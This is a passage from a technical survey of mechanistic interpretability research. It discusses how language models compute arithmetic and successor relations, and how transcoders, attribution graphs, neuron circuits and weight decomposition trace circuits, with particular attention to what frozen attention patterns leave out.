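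The addition relies on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP. They fall into groups, each handling one wave with a period such as 2, 5 or 10. A neuron in the period-10 group is most active for sums that share a last digit, which Nikankin and colleagues would describe as a digit rule. Its output to the residual stream lies along the directions of the period-10 wave. In these neurons, at least, rules and waves describe the same thing. The groups suggest more organisation than Nikankin and colleagues' phrase "bag of heuristics" implies.

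In this Llama model, MLP neurons compute the short waves, including the last digit. This supports the MLP side of the disagreement, but it can't show what attention does in a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL. The waves may not be Llama's whole mechanism, because Feucht and colleagues had to make them ten times stronger than normal to control the model's answers.

In vision-language models, the components that do a calculation can depend on whether the problem is presented as text or as an image. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, gave three of these models problems in both forms, including sums and questions that required counting objects of one kind. They searched both heads and single MLP neurons. Across five tasks, the circuits for text and images shared only about 18% of their components. But the components that produced the answer at the last token were largely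 interchangeable between the two, so different components can do much the same job.

### Heads that count

The best candidate for a counterexample is the successor head, an attention head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "2" into "3". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models. Such a head seems to do a small calculation in its output map, with no MLP afterwards.

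To test for one, Gould and colleagues assume that a head attends only to a single token $t$, and compute the logits it would then produce:

$$W_U\, W_O W_V\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

This is the table that Elhage and colleagues used for one-layer models, except that the embedding goes through MLP0 before it reaches the head. If $t$ is "Monday", the head passes when "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. Gould and colleagues repeated this test for numbers up to 200, months, letters and several other sequences. A head counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens.

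So the test measures MLP0 and the head together, as the copying test for IOI name movers did. It can't show what the head would do with the embedding alone. MLP0 can't predict successors by itself. When Gould and colleagues decoded the model's state just after MLP0, fewer than 1% of the predictions were successors. After "Sunday", for example, the prediction was "morning".

For numbers, at least, MLP0 seems to supply a token's place in its sequence, and the head seems to move it on by one. In Pythia 1.4B, MLP0's output contains features for the last digit of that place. The feature for 2, for example, is present in "32", "February" and "twelve". Some neurons in MLP0 peak at every tenth number. Gould and colleagues took MLP0's output for "fifth", subtracted the feature for 5 and added the one for 7, and the head then produced "eighth". When the new digit was higher than the old one, such edits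 worked in 89% of cases with the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% with months. They did not work for weekdays or letters.

The clock shows why a head could manage this when it can't add two arbitrary numbers. Moving on by one on the circle with period 10 always means turning by 36 degrees:

$$\cos(\alpha + 36^\circ) = \cos\alpha\cos 36^\circ - \sin\alpha\sin 36^\circ$$

The values for 36 degrees never change, so a head can store them in its weights and needs only linear operations. In a sum, both angles vary from prompt to prompt. We don't know whether successor heads work by rotation, but a fixed step is much easier for a head to compute than addition.

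In GPT-2 small, the successor head is 9.1, the same head that appears in the greater-than circuit. Gould, Ho and colleagues, in *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, identified it with prompts such as "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". It was the only head that ranked the right day above the other six every time. But it wasn't enough to complete the task. Disabling MLP0 did more damage than disabling any other MLP. The small circuit that got all seven days right had two heads and two MLPs:

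- **MLP0** prepares the token for the heads.
- **Head 9.1** favours the next day.
- **Head 10.3** copies the current day, which helps days outscore unrelated words.
- **MLP 9** then suppresses the current day.

Without MLP 9, the circuit failed on two of the seven prompts. The researchers also had to force both heads to attend entirely to the day, although head 9.1 normally gives the day only about a fifth of its attention. The circuit therefore shows what these parts can do together under conditions that the model doesn't create by itself.

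The overlap with greater-than complicates the earlier division between heads that copy the start year and MLPs that compare it. Gould and colleagues report that successor heads favour later items in general over earlier ones, not just the next item. If head 9.1 does this with two-digit years, it makes part of the comparison itself, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka would be partly right to call it a "comparison head". The logit lens readings in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* mainly suggest copying. Passing every two-digit year through MLP0 and head 9.1, then comparing how much the head raises the logits of earlier and later years, would test this directly.

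Xu ablated heads for the greater-than task in newer models. Removing five heads that attend to the start year reduced accuracy by 69 points in Pythia 1B, but by 1 point in OLMo 1B and 5 points in OLMoE. The Pythia result shows that those heads are necessary in that model, but not whether they only deliver the year or also help compare it.

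## Neuron and feature circuits that hold attention fixed

Studies of greater-than comparison, factual recall and arithmetic found that MLPs did much of the decisive computation, but researchers usually had to examine neurons one by one to describe it. From 2024, researchers developed tools that include an MLP's internal components in a circuit from the start. Most of these tools hold attention patterns fixed, so they can trace how a model processes a word but not why its heads attended to that word, the step the IOI circuit explained best.

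### Transcoders

A feature that a person could name is usually spread over many neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore trained a substitute for the MLP layer, called a transcoder. It receives the same input as the MLP and learns to produce the same output, but it has many more units and uses only a few of them at a time:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

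ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of one feature. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, written $e_i$ below, is the direction the feature responds to, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_i$, is the direction it writes. An ordinary MLP neuron also has one input and one output direction, so the main difference lies in the training, which minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

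The first term penalises any difference from the real MLP's output. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A sparse autoencoder has a similar design but learns to reproduce its own input. It can show which features are present before and after an MLP, but not how the MLP computes the later features from the earlier ones.

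The link between a feature before a real MLP and a feature after it runs through thousands of neurons. How much each neuron passes on depends on everything else in its input, so the strength of the link changes from prompt to prompt. A transcoder moves the nonlinearity inside the features. An active feature $i$ adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream, and a feature $j$ in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with $e_j$. Leaving aside normalisation, feature $i$ therefore contributes

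$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of feature $j$ at the same position. Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 3 contributes 1.5 and an activation of 1 contributes 0.5. One can compute the dot product for any pair of features without running the model.

The same method works for tokens. For one feature in GPT-2 small's MLP0, the tokens whose embeddings best matched its input direction included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Eastern European surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues also tried to work out what randomly chosen features did without reading any text that activated them. One feature in layer 8 received input from features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responded to semicolons between academic citations, then confirmed this by looking at the text that activated it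 most.

### Greater-than with fewer parts

Dunefsky and colleagues then returned to the greater-than task, using prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17". On a single prompt, their method traced the prediction back to features in MLP 10, then through head 9.1 to earlier layers, which agrees with the original circuit. They then ran the prompt with each of the century's 100 start years and selected the MLP 10 features whose activations varied most. Based on the weights alone, the strongest connections to these features through head 9.1 came from MLP 0 features for two-digit numbers. Only about 100 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

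The three features that varied most each respond to start years in a certain range, raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones. This describes MLP 10 more simply than the original study did, where it took about ten neurons together to make a rough comparison.

Dunefsky and colleagues compared the two descriptions by keeping only the features or neurons that varied most and zeroing the rest. With fewer than 24 units, the features performed better than the neurons. The 24th feature raised all years about equally, and adding it sharply reduced performance. The transcoder recovered most of the original performance with a handful of features, but never all of it.

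This comparison probably makes neurons look worse than they are. Variation is only a rough guide to a neuron's importance, and the original study ranked neurons by patching each one instead. Zeroing transcoder features, which are zero most of the time, also disrupts the model less than zeroing neurons whose usual output the model may rely on.

The analysis measures what head 9.1 supplies to MLP 10, not the head's own effect on the logits, so it doesn't show whether the head only copies the start year or also favours later years itself. It also doesn't explain why the head attends to the start year, because the method takes attention patterns as fixed, which Dunefsky and colleagues list as a limitation.

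### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to much larger models at Anthropic. They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one.

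Cross-layer transcoders shorten the chains of features. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it is inaccurate if the real model builds up the signal layer by layer.

The features are an imperfect replacement for the MLPs. When they took over from all the MLPs of the 18-layer model, the top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make three changes:

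1. They add an error term to each MLP's reconstructed output, so that it exactly matches the real one.
2. They freeze the scale factors used in normalisation.
3. They freeze every head's attention pattern at its values on that prompt.

The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible output tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

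$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes between them, through the residual stream and through the frozen heads. Because all these routes are linear, the input to a feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges (apart from constant terms). Elhage and colleagues had frozen attention patterns in the same way to expand models without MLPs into sums of paths. Transcoders extend the method to models that have them, and the finding that Claude adds numbers along two parallel paths came from such graphs.

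Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read connections directly from the weights, as Dunefsky and colleagues had done, but had mixed success. Because millions of features share one residual stream, many pairs have large weights between them even though they never activate together. Weighting the connections by how often features are active together made them easier to interpret, but the result depends on the text used to measure how often that happens. For adding small numbers, they could restrict the search to a few thousand relevant features, and most connections made sense without this weighting.

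### What a frozen head hides

The two tokens "Aunt Sally" are enough to show what freezing attention leaves out. Suppose a head at "Sally" copies information from "Aunt", which activates a feature for "the previous word was Aunt". The numbers here are invented:

- The head's attention score for "Aunt" is 2.2 higher than its score for "Sally", so it puts 90% of its attention on "Aunt".
- The whole difference of 2.2 comes from a match between a "first name" feature at "Sally", which affects the query, and a "title" feature at "Aunt", which affects the key.
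- An "Aunt" feature at the first token has an activation of 2, and the head's output map turns each unit of it into 1.5 units of input to the target feature.

The edge from the "Aunt" feature to the target is 0.9 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.7. Removing the "first name" feature would make the scores equal, so the head would divide its attention equally between the tokens, and the target's input would fall to 0.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 1.5.

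| Feature removed | Attention to "Aunt" in the model | Target's input in the model | Target's input according to the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| "Aunt" | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| "First name" | 50% | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| "Title" | 50% | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The graph correctly shows what the head carried, but it has no edge from "first name" or "title" to the target, even though removing either would cut the target's input by almost half.

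An attribution graph treats heads as part of the connections between MLP features, the reverse of the IOI analysis, in which Wang and colleagues treated MLPs as part of the connections between heads. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a graph should contain an edge from "Mary" to the prediction, because the name movers copy that name. But it would leave out the main effect of the S-inhibition heads, which is to change where the name movers attend.

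The usual experiments for checking a graph can't reveal the gap either. Ameisen and colleagues suppress features in the real model and measure what changes downstream, but they keep the attention patterns frozen here as well, so the tests miss any effect that suppressing a feature would have had on where a head attends. The completeness test for the IOI circuit similarly could not reveal gaps involving MLPs.

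Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this limit makes their graphs "essentially useless". One is the sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, which Claude completes by repeating her name. The graph mainly shows that Claude predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. They call this "a kind of regression", since methods from 2021 could explain how a two-layer model finds the right word to copy. Another case is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but not to anything that identifies 1945 as correct.

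They also say they concentrated on cases where attention wasn't central. The published graphs are therefore weak evidence about how often MLPs are decisive in general, because the selection favoured behaviours where they are.

Error terms also leave gaps in these circuits. When a user disguised a request for malware by scrambling its words, nearly all the nodes at those words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had triggered Claude's refusal.

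The limits apply beyond Anthropic's models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method that works on models of up to 14 billion parameters. They note that its edge weights are exact only when the attention patterns are fixed, and that the circuits often miss features relevant to attention.

### Explaining where heads attend

Four months after *Circuit Tracing*, Kamath and colleagues published a partial remedy. A head's attention score depends on the product of a query and a key. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, one can multiply out the product and get a sum over pairs of features:

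$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, \big(f_i^{\,T}\, W_{QK}\, f_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $f_i$ at the position the head attends from, $b_j$ is the activation of feature $f_j$ at the position it might attend to, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. In the invented example, the pair "first name" and "title" would contribute 2.2. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to work similarly. The heads that move information from "Aunt" to "Sally" do so mainly because features for first names match features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr."

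Explaining attention also requires knowing which heads carried each edge. The number of possible routes through heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans a single layer and they can divide it among that layer's heads. But the real MLPs now lie between the features, so the edges through them are no longer linear, as they were with transcoders, and may hold only for the prompt at hand.

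For the multiple-choice question, some heads attended to "correct answer" features on the tokens of the right option. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to A or C changed which answer the model gave. The origin of these features is less clear because error terms obscured much of their input.

Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In their most surprising result, Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and other heads do so when they don't. They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the right colour and compares it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer to "No". The same heads appear to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

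In this case the decision lies largely in where the heads attend, which is hard to reconcile with a strict routing view. A graph with frozen attention would have shown "banana" features reaching the colour word, but not the comparison that sent them there.

The method explains attention scores better than attention itself, because a high score for one token has little effect if another token scores even higher. Kamath and colleagues can inspect every position's score but have no automatic way to identify the competing tokens that matter. They also mention earlier work that applied the same kind of analysis to important heads in the IOI circuit, using a list that Wang and colleagues had compiled by hand.

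*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by splitting the space in which a head compares queries with keys into a few interpretable parts. A head's score is high when the features of a query and a key align within one of these parts.

### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question the main reason for building transcoders. They argue that earlier comparisons underrated neurons by measuring the wrong thing. Researchers comparing sparse features with "neurons" often used the numbers in an MLP's output, each of which mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the hidden neurons. As Elhage and colleagues had noted, there is a reason for training to align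 features with hidden neurons, but not with the individual numbers in the output.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 sentence pairs to score every unit's contribution to the logit difference, then tested the highest-scoring units on 40 new pairs. If the circuit is good, the model's preference should survive when they mean-ablate all the other units and disappear when they ablate the circuit itself.

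Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar scores. When Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients, a standard scoring method, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. A newer method, RelP, closed this gap, and about 200 of the model's nearly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect results. Two Gemma 2 models also needed far fewer hidden neurons than MLP outputs.

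Arora and colleagues then traced how Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These neurons fell into groups such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic researchers had used cross-layer transcoders to find matching groups in Claude. Changing the activations of five of the six groups in Llama changed its top prediction. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made Llama answer with the state instead of its capital.

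The belief that neurons were too tangled to use combined the claim that any behaviour would involve too many neurons with the claim that each neuron would mean too many things. These results are strong evidence against the first claim, at least for narrow tasks. The arithmetic studies also found that small shares of neurons were enough.

The second claim has held up better. One neuron important for subject-verb agreement has strongly negative activations on plural subjects in English, but its positive activations include Spanish and Portuguese verbs for "can". Even a small circuit can therefore contain neurons with mixed meanings. Arora and colleagues also had to choose the 23 neurons by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

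The results from Arora and colleagues weaken the case that transcoders are necessary. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but they switched off every neuron below a certain activation. Arora and colleagues point out that this work left out the simplest comparison, which keeps all the neurons.

The problem with attention remains in neuron circuits. RelP also freezes attention patterns when it scores neurons, although the final tests run on the unmodified model. In the sentence about secretaries, the important neurons at "secretaries" are mostly in the middle layers and respond to whether a noun is plural. Those at "cars" are in later layers and affect the form of the verb. Some head has to carry the first noun's grammatical number forward and keep it separate from the second's, but the circuit contains only neurons. The heads keep running during the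 test, so the score for 200 neurons also includes the effect of all the model's attention, much as the IOI circuit's score included the MLPs.

### Splitting attention and MLP weights alike

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid choosing between heads and MLPs by decomposing the weights of both in the same way. Their method, which they developed at the company Goodfire, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, plus a small remainder:

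$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^{\,T}$$

Each part reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. Training optimizes the parts so that only a few are necessary at any token. The model must still work when the others are switched off in many combinations, including those an adversarial search selects to do as much damage as possible.

Braun and colleagues applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. The decomposition used about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each token. Since the query and key matrices are split too, an attention score becomes a sum over pairs of query parts and key parts. Ignoring the effect of distance between tokens, one pair contributes

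$$(v_Q \cdot x_i)\,(u_Q \cdot u_K)\,(v_K \cdot x_j)$$

to the score between positions $i$ and $j$. As with transcoders, the middle factor comes from the weights alone.

This changes which causes a circuit can include:

| Method | Causes it can name | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder circuits | MLP features, and heads that carry them | Why a head attends where it does |
| Attribution graphs | MLP features and input tokens | Attention patterns, and the sources of error terms |
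| Attribution of attention scores | Pairs of features behind a score, and heads behind an edge | How MLPs compute the features, beyond a local estimate |
| Neuron circuits | Individual MLP neurons | Attention patterns, and which heads carry information |
| Weight decomposition | Parts of attention and MLP matrices | How the parts interact nonlinearly, beyond a local estimate |

The model's prediction of "her" after "The princess lost" shows the benefit of breaking down attention as well as the MLPs. Parts of the first MLP respond to "princess" and other words about women. Value and output parts of the last attention layer carry this information to "lost". The query and key parts involved are active on almost every token, which suggests that the model attends to "princess" because it generally attends to the previous token. Parts of a later MLP respond to the verb and favour an object pronoun.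 Removing the attention output part changes the top prediction to "his".

The decomposition also suggests that a single head may be the wrong unit of analysis. One query part and one key part account for much of the attention to recent tokens in layer 1, and both are spread over several heads, so a search over heads would divide this one mechanism among them.

The full graph for "her" has 150 parts. Braun and colleagues also found a six-part version that would look excellent by the usual standard of faithfulness, since it gave "her" a probability of 89.5%, compared with 58.6% in the original model. Switching off the remaining parts by random amounts raised the probability to 96.9%, but it fell below 0.05% when an adversarial search chose the amounts. The six parts are enough to favour "her", but they don't suppress other parts that would favour different words. Braun and colleagues think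 the same problem affects much of circuit research, because many studies select components without adversarial tests.

Braun and colleagues' own decomposition isn't fully robust either. In the same kind of test, the 150-part graph gave "her" 44.3%. For the whole model, the decomposition held up reasonably well against about 20 steps of adversarial search but failed badly at 160. They argue that perfect robustness may not be desirable, since an adversary can combine parts in ways the model never would. Even without an adversary, keeping only the parts marked as necessary reduced the quality of the model's predictions to about what it had been after roughly a tenth of its training.
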